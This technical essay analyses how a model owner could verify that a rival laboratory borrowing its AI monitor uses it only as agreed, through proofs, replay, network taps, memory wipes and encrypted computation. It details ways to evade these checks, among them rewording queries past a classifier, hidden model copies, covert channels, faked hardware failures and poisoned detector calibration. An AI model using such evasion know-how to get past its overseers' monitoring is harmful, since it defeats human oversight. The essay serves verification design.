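The detection formula assumes that one failed entry is enough to show that the borrower broke the rules. That is reasonable for a rule about format, but not for a classifier that wrongly rejects 1% of honest exchanges. Among the 950 entries proved each day, nine or ten honest ones would fail, give or take three. The 3,150 forbidden uses would add only three more failures, so the owner could not tell a day with these uses from a normal one.

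Averaging over time helps somewhat. In a month, honest entries would produce about 285 failures in the sample, with a standard deviation of 17. Misuse would have to add about 50 more failures to stand out by three standard deviations, which corresponds to more than 50,000 forbidden uses. With this seemingly small error rate, the owner can expect to catch misuse only when it reaches tens of thousands of uses, rather than a few thousand.

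The formula also assumes that the rule rejects every forbidden use the owner samples. If the rule rejects only half of them, the borrower can make twice as many forbidden uses at the same risk of being caught. If the borrower has reworded its questions until they all pass the classifier, neither a larger sample nor a proof of the entire log would help. Sampling also can't find uses that the borrower never logged.

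### Deterring a borrower that must stay hidden

MIRI uses the term *covert adversary*, from a 2010 paper by Aumann and Lindell, for a party that exploits gaps in monitoring but complies when it is likely to be caught. A laboratory that borrows a rival's monitor seems to fit this description, because it wants to keep the model and its reputation and could lose both after one proven breach. A laboratory that no longer cared about being caught would need a different response, such as cutting off its access.

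If one chip produces the proofs, a borrower that cheats until the owner catches it would get about 1,050 forbidden answers on average, and it would keep whatever it learned from them. The penalty therefore has to exceed what those answers are worth to the borrower. The capped damages in Anthropic's current terms might not be enough by themselves. Losing the monitor and being publicly exposed as a cheat would hurt the borrower more, though it is hard to say how much.

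Some borrowers would stop long before 3,150 uses. A laboratory that refuses to run a 5% risk of exposure could use the model only 54 times. But a laboratory that believed it was about to overtake its competitors permanently might accept a 50% risk, so the penalty would have to be larger to deter it.

### Whether a few thousand uses matter

The value of 3,150 forbidden answers to the borrower depends on their length. If each answer is a single bit, they total less than 400 bytes, which might not be enough to extract even one 500-token answer. If each is a 500-token explanation, the borrower gets about 1.6 million tokens, enough for thousands of code reviews or a small set of training examples.

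Neither amount would automate a laboratory's research. For a borrower with 30,000 agents, 3,150 answers in total would be about one for every ten agents. Sampling is a strong check on bulk use. If a borrower used just 1% of its million daily exchanges for research, it would make 10,000 forbidden uses a day, and the owner would have a more than 99.99% chance of catching it on the first day, provided that honest entries never fail.

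Random sampling is much weaker against a few well-chosen questions. A laboratory might make only a few dozen decisions a year that determine how its next model turns out, such as which architecture to scale up or which training run to abandon. If a rival's model has better judgement, asking it 50 questions about those decisions could be worth more than asking 3,000 about small bugs. The owner would have less than a 5% chance of noticing those 50 questions. The owner could raise that chance to over 99% with 100 chips producing proofs, at something like seven times the cost of running the monitor.

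### The dispute over practicality

Until recently, most people who wrote about verifying AI development thought zero-knowledge proofs required too much computing. Baker and co-authors estimated in 2025 that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang.

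In 2026, a self-described non-expert challenged this view in online forum notes about a treaty that allows data centres to run models but not to train them. In the author's experiments with tiny models, proving one output token took over a million times as long as computing it. If a data centre set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion. A cheat could expect to produce about a billion false tokens before being caught. That is a few gigabytes of data, which the author considered harmless in that setting.

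In the discussion under the notes, a participant who had consulted specialists corrected this estimate, pointing out that proving one token also requires proving every token before it. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, this multiplies the work by another 10,000, so the data centre could prove only one token in ten trillion. The specialists also said that solutions were on the way.

For a lent monitor the correction hardly matters. A chatbot reads its context once and then writes many tokens, but a monitor reads 10,000 tokens to produce a single verdict, so the proof covers the same tokens as the run. FlashProve's measured overhead already includes them. The larger difference is how much cheating each side can tolerate. A billion tokens is 2 million explanations of 500 tokens, and an owner could not ignore a leak that large to a competitor. The forum argument is right that sampling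 makes a high overhead practical, but an owner who worries about thousands of uses still needs proofs with an overhead far below a millionfold.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, writing in June 2026, apply sampling to training. Before the run, the trainer publishes hashes of its training plan, data and initial weights. During the run, its chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. A *network tap*, a device that copies or hashes traffic on a data-centre link, records what passes between machines. An auditor can later pick any step. The trainer reruns it from saved weights and proves that the results match the published hashes and the tapped traffic.

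For each matrix product, the auditor picks 4,605 entries at random, and the proof covers only those. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, sampling makes the proof about 82,000 times smaller than a proof of the whole computation.

The authors estimate that proving one full step this way would still take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost about $14,000. They assume a run of 100,000 steps that costs $100 million, or $1,000 a step, so checking every step would cost 14 times as much as the training. They therefore check only ten steps in full, along with 10,000 single operations, 500 single layers and 100 chains of six layers, for a total of about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. Everything the trainer has to do during the run would add between 2% and 10%. At the assumed price of $2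 per chip-hour, the example borrower's single proving chip would cost $48 a day.

Most of these numbers are estimates. The paper assumes that each chip can prove about a million constraints (the small equations that make up a proof) per second. It also assumes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, and expects the true number to be between 50 and 150. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of *backpropagation*, the step that works out how to adjust the weights, for a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The paper calls this the riskiest part of its plan and says that a failure there would force a redesign. It lists 13 open problems and thinks a working prototype is about three years away.

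The proposal could eventually help enforce a ban on training on the lent model's verdicts. But the first version covers only the initial training of models that use all their parameters for every token. It leaves out reinforcement learning, where a borrower would most likely use verdicts as rewards.

### Re-running entries instead of proving them

*Replay* means running the model again on a logged input and comparing the result with the logged output. It takes about as much computing as the original run. One chip could replay about 70,000 of the borrower's transcripts a day, or one in 15. The owner would then have a 95% chance of catching at least one forbidden use if the borrower made around 42 of them. If the same chip produced proofs instead, the borrower would have to make 3,150 forbidden uses for the owner to have the same chance.

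But the machine doing the replay has to read the transcript. Song notes that re-running works for a verifier who has the weights, the full text and the random seed. The owner has only the weights, and the borrower doesn't want to hand over the text, so both sides would have to trust the machine or tightly restrict what can leave it.

Rounding is the other difficulty, because two honest runs on the same input can give different verdicts when the model's scores for "clear" and "flag" are almost equal. The owner could accept near matches, but then a dishonest borrower could blame rounding for a false entry.

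MIRI's experiments suggest that the differences are less random than they look. The researchers ran unmodified serving software on several kinds of Nvidia chip, mostly with inputs of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the researchers kept the same chip model, software versions, number format, *batch size* (the number of requests the chip handles together) and way of splitting the model across chips. The one exception was a routine for certain compressed models, in which parallel parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish. Major library updates shifted intermediate values by 1% to 5%.

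The borrower can record most of these conditions once, because they rarely change. Only the batch size varies from moment to moment, and logging it takes one extra number per run. For inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting how the model read its input, which suits a monitor that reads long transcripts. The disadvantage is that rounding on these long inputs can't reveal a hidden request that the borrower slipped into the same batch, as it can on short ones.

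The owner doesn't need identical chips either. MIRI's software for predicting a chip's rounding imitates four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. It reproduced the intermediate values of Qwen 3 4B exactly, including in a full pass through the model. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the approach would work for a frontier model, which is far larger and runs on more complicated software.

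Another approach is to make the results independent of the batch size from the start. MIRI cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one set of routines that does this, made by the company Thinking Machines, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that its own set has very little overhead. Even with a 20% loss, the example borrower would need only three or four more chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a training overhead of 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for 8,192 tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model. Most of that overhead comes from backpropagation, which a monitor doesn't use.

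Chips also make silent errors. The same paper cites a rate of about one per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 15 or so chips that run the example monitor would make an error every one to nine months, which is too rare to excuse repeated mismatches.

The log and the check must use the same version of the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software with FlashProve's integer version. None matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A one-token verdict has far fewer chances to differ than a long reply, but the result is another reason for the borrower to run the integer model from the start.

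### Checking a little of every entry

The owner could also check a small part of many computations instead of checking a few in full. *Seal, Then Sample* divides a model into blocks of layers, commits to the values that pass between them, and proves the first block, the last block and a random selection of the rest. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving 7 of the 47 blocks took 22% of the time needed to prove them all.

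The guarantee for any single answer can be very weak. In the paper's run of a 70-billion-parameter model, the prover had to prove 3 of 161 randomly chosen blocks, so a single false block had a 1.9% chance of being detected. Raising the chance of detecting this kind of cheating to 95% would take 160 independent audits.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* replaces a full proof with spot checks. The prover builds a Merkle tree over the *trace*, the record of every intermediate value in the run, and opens a few randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The opened values total about 1.7 megabytes per answer, or 3.4 megabytes if they have to include weights.

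The method gains this speed by giving up some soundness. It relies on the observation that models which behave differently also produce clearly different traces, so checking a random path is likely to expose a fake. The researchers tried several ways of forging a trace, including using optimisation to reconstruct one that fits a false output, and none escaped detection, though a cleverer forgery might. The researchers recommend the method for repeated queries and for provers who face penalties when caught, and both conditions apply to a borrower with a million transcripts a day.

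A borrower would have reason to hesitate because the verifier sees the opened values. The paths run back to the input, so these values would probably reveal parts of the transcripts. The method also tests only whether a computation is genuine, so a genuine trace of a forbidden question would pass. The owner would still need a permitted-use rule to reject it.

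## Checking that no use was left out of the log

Proofs and replay both start from a log entry, so neither can detect a run that the borrower never logged. How serious this gap is depends on who holds the weights.

A borrower that holds the model's weights can copy them. At one byte per weight, a model with 400 billion parameters is a 400-gigabyte file, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100 chips. The borrower could run the official copy as agreed, prove every run, and use a second copy in another building to answer its research questions. To rule this out, the borrower would have to show that the machines the owner knows about made no unlogged runs and that no other machine ran the model. More records would not help, because the owner would still not know whether they were complete.

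Running the model only on the owner's or a neutral host's machines solves most of the problem. The borrower never has the weights, so every query has to go through the host, which can write the log itself. The owner then needs to know only that the host logs honestly and that the weights don't leave its machines. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities meant to protect models even from the most capable states, using strict internal partitions and *data diodes*, devices that let data flow in only one direction. RAND claims that operators could build them today with proven technologies. However, the borrower has to send its transcripts to somebody else's machines.

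Engineers have proposed several physical checks for the harder case, in which the borrower keeps the weights. Most come from work on treaties that would let data centres run AI models but not train them.

### Hashing everything on the wire

A network tap sits on the cable between a group of machines and the outside world and records whatever passes, whether or not the borrower reports it. The borrower's researchers can't use an answer until it leaves the machine, so an unlogged answer has to cross the tap too. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, follows a request through such a system. Applied to a lent monitor, the steps are:

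1. A transcript enters the monitored machines and a verdict leaves over the same cable, mixed with file transfers, login sessions and other traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without knowing where one message ends and the next begins.
3. Both laboratories receive the hashes and note when they arrived.
4. The borrower keeps the traffic itself and writes a *manifest*, a list of what each run of hashes contains.
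5. The owner later picks some hashes at random. The borrower must enter the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers, which rebuilds the messages and re-runs the model.

Suppose the borrower secretly asks the model a research question and lists the answer in the manifest as part of a file download. If the owner picks that stretch of traffic to check, the rebuilt message will not be the file. If the borrower supplies a real file instead, its hash will not match the tap's hash. Every stretch of outgoing traffic must therefore match an entry in the usage log or another declared purpose.

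Storing all this traffic is affordable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) considers a data centre whose 100,000 chips write 200 million tokens a second. In the worst case, a year's output would fill 1,260 petabytes of disks costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The example borrower's transcripts come to about 15 terabytes a year, which would fit on one €500 disk.

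The owner could guess a short message, such as a verdict, from its hash if nothing else in the packet was unpredictable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess any sensible text of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing a hundred packets together prevents this.

Taps are common in other industries. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the German stock exchange uses 60 devices to capture its trading traffic in Frankfurt. A hashing tap that two rivals could both rely on is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* announces that Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines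 taps and replay on a rack of H200 chips, and that the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such checks. The announcement gives no results for either.

### Two processors that check each other

The owner would not trust hashes from a chip that the borrower controls, and the borrower would not let the owner's chip read its traffic and send messages back to the owner. Inspecting the chip could not rule out sabotage, because researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip's chemical doping without adding any circuitry. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, each side's processor checks the other's.

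The owner's processor computes the hashes and sends them over an optical fibre. A splitter, which is just fused glass, diverts a copy of the light to the borrower. The borrower hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the owner's processor sent the same hashes and nothing else.

The owner's processor could still signal through the timing or shape of the light pulses. The hashes therefore pass through a device belonging to the borrower, which resends them as new pulses on a fixed schedule. A second splitter returns a copy to the owner's processor, which confirms that the device did not change the hashes.

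The borrower could also hide messages in the port numbers and other arbitrary values that network packets carry. An *active warden* prevents this by overwriting those values with random numbers. To keep either side from choosing these numbers, the borrower and the owner each commit to a number, then both reveal theirs, and the warden combines the two. The result has a 1 wherever their bits differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. It is random as long as at least one side chose at random. Other researchers have built an active warden from a programmable network switch, but their design relies on a single trusted operator. The two-sided version has been proposed but not built.

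### What can still slip out

The gateway partly prevents the results of hidden runs from being removed, but it does not prevent the runs themselves. The first and last rows below are estimates by Cankaya and colleagues for a data centre with 200,000 chips at full load. The middle row is roughly the level that *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes as achievable with jamming and filters.

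| Hidden channel | Capacity | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|
| Token choices that a replay would excuse as rounding differences | 40 megabits a second | 3.5 trillion |
| Radio, power-line and other physical leaks | 1 kilobit a second | 86 million |
| Faked hardware failures | About 13 bits per failure | About 1,000 |

The first channel could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days, though exact replay would close most of it. Cankaya and colleagues expect some channels to remain, but ones too slow for bulk data. They see the remaining risk as a hidden run that does its work inside the data centre and sends out only a brief result, and they leave that risk to separate checks on how the chips are used. The risk is serious for a lent monitor, because a one-bit answer can settle a choice between two experiments, and faked failures alone could carry about a thousand such answers a day.

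A small perimeter leaves much less room to hide unlogged use. The example monitor runs on about 15 chips. At the failure rate used in that estimate, one per 50,000 chip-hours, one of these chips would fail about every five months, and more frequent failures would look suspicious.

Another reason the perimeter has to be small is that the borrower's research agents may run in the same building as the lent model. Cankaya and colleagues place their gateway where the data centre meets the outside world, so a forbidden answer could reach those agents without crossing it. In that case, the owner would need taps around the monitor's own servers.

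### Memory challenges and wipes

A *memory challenge* tests what data a machine has in its memory. The owner's device requests the data at a random location and times the reply. A server can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, but reading another server's memory takes one or two microseconds, and reading a fast disk takes a few. A quick, correct reply therefore suggests that the data is where the borrower says it is. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that the test can distinguish one server's memory from another's across a data-centre network.

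A *memory wipe* uses the same test to show that a machine holds nothing else. The borrower fills all the memory with random-looking data, and the owner checks samples of it. If the data takes up all the space, there is no room for a hidden copy of the weights or for unlogged answers. The borrower then reloads the agreed model from a committed file.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports early experiments. Sending the data to a whole rack from outside would take two to three hours, so the machine generates it from a short seed, with each value depending on the hashes of earlier ones. The owner knows the seed and can compute the values it plans to ask for. A cheat might discard some values and recompute them on demand, so the system is secure only if

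q < γ,

where q is the number of hashes the machine can compute before the reply is due, and γ is the smallest number it needs to rebuild a missing value. Amodo allowed one millisecond and measured 40.9 million hashes a second, so q was 40,900. It set γ at 65,536, the next power of two.

This protection takes a lot of computation. Filling 130 gibibytes as a single block would take 61 hours and about 2,000 times as many hashes as the memory can hold. Dividing the memory into blocks, each just large enough to keep γ above q, makes filling it much faster.

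Amodo first wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of main memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, along with an attached disk. It then measured speeds on H200 hardware and estimated from them that wiping a GB200 tray, a larger and newer Nvidia unit, would take 43 minutes without disks and possibly more than 24 hours with them. A disk rated at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 when Amodo filled it completely. The borrower can't wipe disks one at a time, because it could move a hidden copy from one to the next.

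Using servers without disks would avoid the longest part of the wipe. A daily wipe would then take 43 minutes, or 3% of the machine's time, though the borrower would need a spare machine to keep monitoring its agents during the wipe. Amodo Design expects to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped. A gibibyte is far too small to hold a frontier model's weights, but it could hold more than 8 billion one-bit answers.

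### Accounting for chip time

If the logged work fully occupies the chips, no time is left for unlogged work. Cankaya's draft proposes simulating how busy the machines should have been and comparing that with what they produced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses FlexHEG, security hardware for AI chips that is still at an early design stage. FlexHEG could use similar accounting to prove that a chip did not perform certain operations.

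Real machines have spare time. If the borrower buys enough chips to handle 1.6 million transcripts on its busiest day, those chips could handle another 600,000 on an ordinary day. The borrower could fill that spare time by running the model on the blank entries that hide its true volume.

Electrical measurements can reveal some kinds of undeclared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector only on permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and idling) so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The model on the chip had only 168 million parameters.

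Using the model to answer a research question would be much harder to detect than training, because answering is the same kind of work as monitoring. A detector trained only on text generation flagged every five-second window of prompt reading. Because a monitor mostly reads, a detector trained only on reading might flag long answers, although Kimpson did not test this. It would not flag a one-word answer, which would look like another verdict.

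The borrower could also sabotage the calibration. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

Measuring a whole facility's power is too coarse to detect unlogged use of a lent monitor. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that the energy used per operation varies with the chip, its firmware and its cooling, so measurements from the verifier's own machines match the facility's only to within a few per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 3% could hide 3,000 chips, or 200 times as many as the example monitor needs.

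### Limits on each output

Another approach limits the data and computation behind each output. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) calls a workload *compartmentalised* if it splits into small, separate jobs. Anyone with a frozen copy of the model and its software should be able to reproduce each job's output from a small input and a limited amount of computation.

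Ordinary use of a model fits within these limits, since a million tokens of input take up only about two megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens would exceed both the data and computation limits about a millionfold. In an online discussion, one of the paper's authors explained that splitting the training into small steps does not help, because each step needs the current weights and the training software's working data, which come to 10 to 20 terabytes for a very large model. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass the checks while training a frontier model, even with an algorithm designed to get around them.

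The limits would not stop a borrower from asking a lent monitor research questions, because a research question is as small and separate as a monitoring query. They could, however, stop the borrower from training a large model on the monitor's verdicts in the same data centre.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a related design that groups chips into small pods, caps the traffic per chip and sends each request to a random pod. It needs no inspection or replay, which helps the borrower's privacy, but it can't find a forbidden question because it doesn't read the traffic.

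Even the protection against training has a gap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of reinforcement learning is running a model to generate and score attempts, which the limits allow. A developer could do that on the 95% of its computing that is verified and update the weights on a hidden 5%. A borrower could use the lent model to score attempts and update its own model elsewhere.

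### The fullest design

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is the fullest architecture so far. It combines taps, replay, resource accounting and physical guards, with memory challenges as an option. Cankaya, who wrote it for hostile states, considers forbidden uses of approved models the hardest violation to catch. He argues that a system able to catch them should also catch unapproved models and hidden training, provided it replays outputs. A lent monitor presents the hardest case from the start, because it is an approved model that could be put to forbidden uses.

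The sampled records go into an *air-gapped* environment (one with no network connection except a few controlled links) inside the borrower's facility. It holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the borrower, one by the owner and one by a third party, each built from independently sourced parts. Every set receives the same records, and no result leaves unless the results from all the sets match.

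The replay needs fast AI chips that neither side fully trusts. A small, simple processor gives them the input but withholds the logged output, so a compromised chip can't copy that output and has to do the computation. If a record breaks the rules, the environment might disclose only the record's hash.

For now, Cankaya prefers this arrangement to zero-knowledge proofs, which he keeps as a "plan B" for when they mature. His main concerns are the computation they require and the difficulty of reproducing a chip's rounding inside a proof. But his estimate of that computation starts from zkLLM, the 2024 system, and proving has since become about 50 times faster. A borrower that runs an integer model also avoids the rounding problem. For one-word verdicts, proofs therefore look more practical than they do in his draft. But they would replace only the sealed environment, and the owner would still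 need the taps and guards to know that the log was complete.

Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks experts to correct it. He wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. One reader objected that exact replay depends on every part of the software, so a single update could break the replay. The two sides would also need a way to tell a technical fault from cheating, which the draft doesn't settle.

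### More coverage means more exposure

A tap around the monitor's 15 chips would record little besides transcripts and verdicts, but it would not cover the borrower's other chips, any of which might run a second copy of the model. To rule that out, the borrower would have to commit to the traffic of every machine that could run the model, including those training the borrower's next model, and let the owner challenge those commitments.

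The challenges would mostly open unrelated work. Suppose 15 of the borrower's 100,000 chips secretly run the lent model. An owner that checks randomly chosen hours of individual chips would need about 20,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 15. On average, all but three of those checks would open unrelated work. Cankaya's simplest taps make this worse because they don't mark where messages begin. The owner therefore has to challenge stretches of traffic long enough to contain whole files, along with whatever else was passing at the time.

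Each check must establish that the machine was not running the lent model. Comparing hashes of the weights is not enough, because the borrower could change the hash by changing a single weight. The sealed environment would have to compare the weights themselves, which means bringing the borrower's own models into a room with the owner's processors. Cankaya warns that in such a room even a leak of a few bits could matter. The laboratories could limit the risk by restricting the output to a yes or no on whether the machine's weights closely resemble the lent ones. Even so, a laboratory might reasonably decide that borrowing a monitor isn't worth the risk to its whole operation.

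### Data centres nobody has declared

All these methods apply only to machines the owner knows about. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared computing outside the scope of their design. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, adopts a regime that depends on moving chips into monitored facilities. Only four of the eight proposals include checking devices outside the chip. Seven include on-site inspectors, who can confirm what is in a building only if they know it exists.

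States might tolerate some hidden chips, because training a frontier model takes so many. The most optimistic target for one proposed agreement is to leave only 0.1% of the world's computing unmonitored. If the world had 10 million AI chips, 10,000 would be unmonitored, enough to run hundreds of copies of the lent model. But the model's owner would have to worry about even a single rented server, which a borrower could hide far more easily than a data centre.

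People are more likely than instruments to expose such a server. Amodo Design expects technical checks to work alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. People have to pay for the server, install the model and pass its answers to researchers, and any of them might reveal the secret. But a borrower that wanted advice on only a few dozen decisions a year could limit the secret to a handful of people. An owner that fears this kind of misuse should not hand over usable weights. The remaining options are a neutral host or hardware that decrypts the weights only inside an enclave.

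## Keeping the weights and the inputs secret at once

If the owner will not hand over usable weights, the borrower cannot produce a proof alone, because the prover in a system such as FlashProve or Sable computes with every weight in the model and every token of the input. A company that sells answers has both, since it owns the model and its customers send it their prompts. With a lent monitor, the witness is split between two rivals: the owner has the weights θ, and the borrower has the transcripts aᵢ.

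Each side can still prove some facts by itself, because they involve only its own secret. The borrower can show that its transcripts carry valid signatures and include no duplicates, and the owner can show that the weights it uses match its commitment. But checking the equation bᵢ = M(θ, aᵢ, sᵢ) requires both the weights and the transcripts, so one side must reveal its secret, a third machine must hold both, or the two sides must compute the answer together without seeing each other's data.

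| Where the model runs | Who can read the weights | Who can read the transcripts | Who can count the runs | Whom or what one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's servers | Owner | Owner and borrower | Owner | The owner, with the transcripts |
| Borrower's servers | Owner and borrower | Borrower | Borrower | The borrower, with the weights and the log |
| Neutral server | Owner and host | Borrower and host | Host | The host's staff and its security |
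| Enclave | Owner | Borrower | The program in the enclave | The chip maker, the program and anyone who can touch the machine |
| Joint encrypted computation | Owner | Borrower | Owner and borrower | The cryptography and its software, and often that both sides follow the protocol |

The last arrangement also solves the problem of log coverage, because the borrower cannot run the model without the owner's participation, so the owner can count the runs itself. But the borrower cannot set up this kind of protection alone. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, evaluated 50 defences for hosted language models and found that customers needed the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against that provider.

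### Computing on encrypted transcripts

*Homomorphic encryption* lets one party compute on data it cannot read. The borrower encrypts a transcript, the owner runs the model on the encrypted version, and the borrower decrypts the verdict.

The toy monitor from earlier multiplies its input by the weight 3, adds the randomness 5 and takes the remainder modulo 11, so for the input 2 it returns 0 ("clear"). Suppose the borrower's secret key is 1,009. To encrypt the 2, the borrower adds a random multiple of 11, such as 33, and a random multiple of the key, such as 5,045, and sends the owner the total, 5,080. The owner multiplies this by 3, adds 5 and returns 15,245. The borrower divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 110, then divides that by 11 and gets the remainder 0, which means "clear". The owner has seen only the encrypted input, 5,080.

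The added multiple of 11 is called noise, and it grows with every operation. If the noise pushed the hidden total past 1,009, the borrower would decrypt a wrong answer. Real systems therefore refresh their encrypted values from time to time, a slow step called *bootstrapping*.

The noise can also reveal the weights. The borrower knows that it hid the number 35 (2 + 33) under the key, and it can see that 110 = 3 × 35 + 5. The owner can prevent this by adding its own random multiple of 11 to the result. If the owner adds 220, the borrower finds 330 instead of 110, which still leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 11.

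The owner of a lent monitor could put the agreed prompt in front of each encrypted transcript, so the borrower could not change the prompt. The owner could also compare the scores for "clear" and "flag" under encryption and return a single bit. These two steps would enforce two of the restrictions on format without a proof. The owner would still learn the length of each transcript and the time it arrived, unless the borrower padded its transcripts and sent them on a schedule.

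The obstacle is the amount of computation. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 8 billion parameters on an encrypted input of 128 tokens. The run took 366.4 seconds on one H100 chip, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier design on the same hardware. If the time grew only in proportion to the length of the input, a 10,000-token transcript would take about eight hours, and the example borrower's million transcripts a day would need about 330,000 chips.

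*Cachemir* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 100 seconds per generated token for the same model. It saves time by reusing the model's work on earlier tokens, which helps a chatbot writing a long answer much more than a monitor that reads 10,000 tokens and writes one.

The threat model of Fan and colleagues is also too mild for a lent monitor. They treat the weights as public and assume that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn from what it sees. A rival might break the protocol by running a weaker model or returning an encrypted "clear" every time, and the borrower would believe that its agents were behaving. The borrower can test for this by mixing in transcripts of known misbehaviour, which the rival cannot recognise because they are encrypted.

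### Computing on shares

In *secure multi-party computation*, several parties compute a result together while each keeps its own input secret. Most such systems for language models use *secret sharing*, which splits a number into random-looking pieces called shares. For example, 5 can be split modulo 11 into the shares 9 and 7, because 9 + 7 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. Neither share alone reveals anything about the original number.

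Addition is easy, because each party adds the shares it holds. Multiplying two secret numbers takes some preparation. Suppose the borrower's input is a = 5 and the owner's weight is θ = 3, and each side holds one share of both. Beforehand, a *dealer* picks two random numbers, say u = 2 and v = 9, and gives the parties shares of u, of v and of their product w, which is 18, or 7 modulo 11. The parties then reveal two differences:

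d = a − u = 3

e = θ − v = −6, or 5 modulo 11

Both look random to anyone who does not know u and v. The parties can now compute shares of the product from

aθ = w + dv + eu + de = 7 + 27 + 10 + 15 = 59,

which leaves 4, as does 5 × 3 = 15. The parties must use new random numbers for each multiplication. If they used the same u for two inputs, the difference between the two revealed values would equal the difference between the inputs.

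Matrix products suit this method because the parties can handle many multiplications in one exchange of messages. The functions between them, such as exponentials, need comparisons and several rounds of messages, and they take up most of the time. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) speeds up these functions by turning each one into the same two standard operations, a batch of comparisons and a table lookup. It ran 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA, a leading earlier system that also uses graphics chips.

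Many of these designs have a customer split its data between two servers and assume that the servers do not collude, which is a bold assumption if one company runs both. With a lent monitor, the owner and the borrower can act as the two servers, and neither has a reason to give its rival the missing share of its own secret. The dealer is a greater risk, because it could expose one side's data by helping the other. The two laboratories would need a dealer they both trust or a slower protocol that doesn't need one.

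Ma and colleagues assume that both parties follow the protocol. Other protocols also protect against a party that cheats, but they require considerably more computation. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems for running models on private data. It found that most tests assumed two parties who follow the protocol and used small models from the era of BERT, a 2018 text model. The largest model tested with conventional protections had 13 billion parameters. For a model with about 70 billion, the review projects minutes to hours of computing per token and terabytes of communication for the initial set-up.

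The speeds of these systems are hard to compare. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems had directly comparable published results. They also warn about schemes that need less computation because they divide a model between machines or shuffle its internal values without encrypting them. Researchers have recovered weights from one such defence and reconstructed inputs from another.

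### Cheap checking, for those who already have privacy

A party that cannot see the data it is processing also cannot tell which parts are a test. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check whether a provider ran the right model. The user hides three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt and arranges the attention step so that they do not affect the other tokens. The provider returns the model's scores at every position, and the user compares the scores for the three hidden tokens with a stored list of correct ones.

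The scores identify a model very precisely. Rounding differences between honest runs changed them by at most about 11 on the researchers' measure of distance, while one small step of extra training changed them by at least 471. A provider guessing the positions of the three test tokens in a 10,000-token prompt would succeed about once in 170 billion attempts.

But a provider could process only a random part of the prompt and hope it included all three. If it skipped half the tokens, it would succeed about one time in eight. The second protocol makes this harder by adding one of 100 secret patterns to all the other tokens. A small program then predicts the pattern from the model's final internal values, and it was right about 99% of the time on a model with 1 billion parameters. At that accuracy, an honest run on a 10,000-token transcript would still produce about 100 errors, so the borrower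 would have to tolerate some mismatches.

The second protocol, running on SIGMA, took 22.1 seconds to produce one token from a 131-token input to Llama-2-7B. zkLLM, the 2024 proof system, took 369.7 seconds for about the same input. The second protocol's result assumes that the weights are public, the parties do not all collude, a trusted party prepares the stored scores and the small programs, and a statistical guarantee is good enough.

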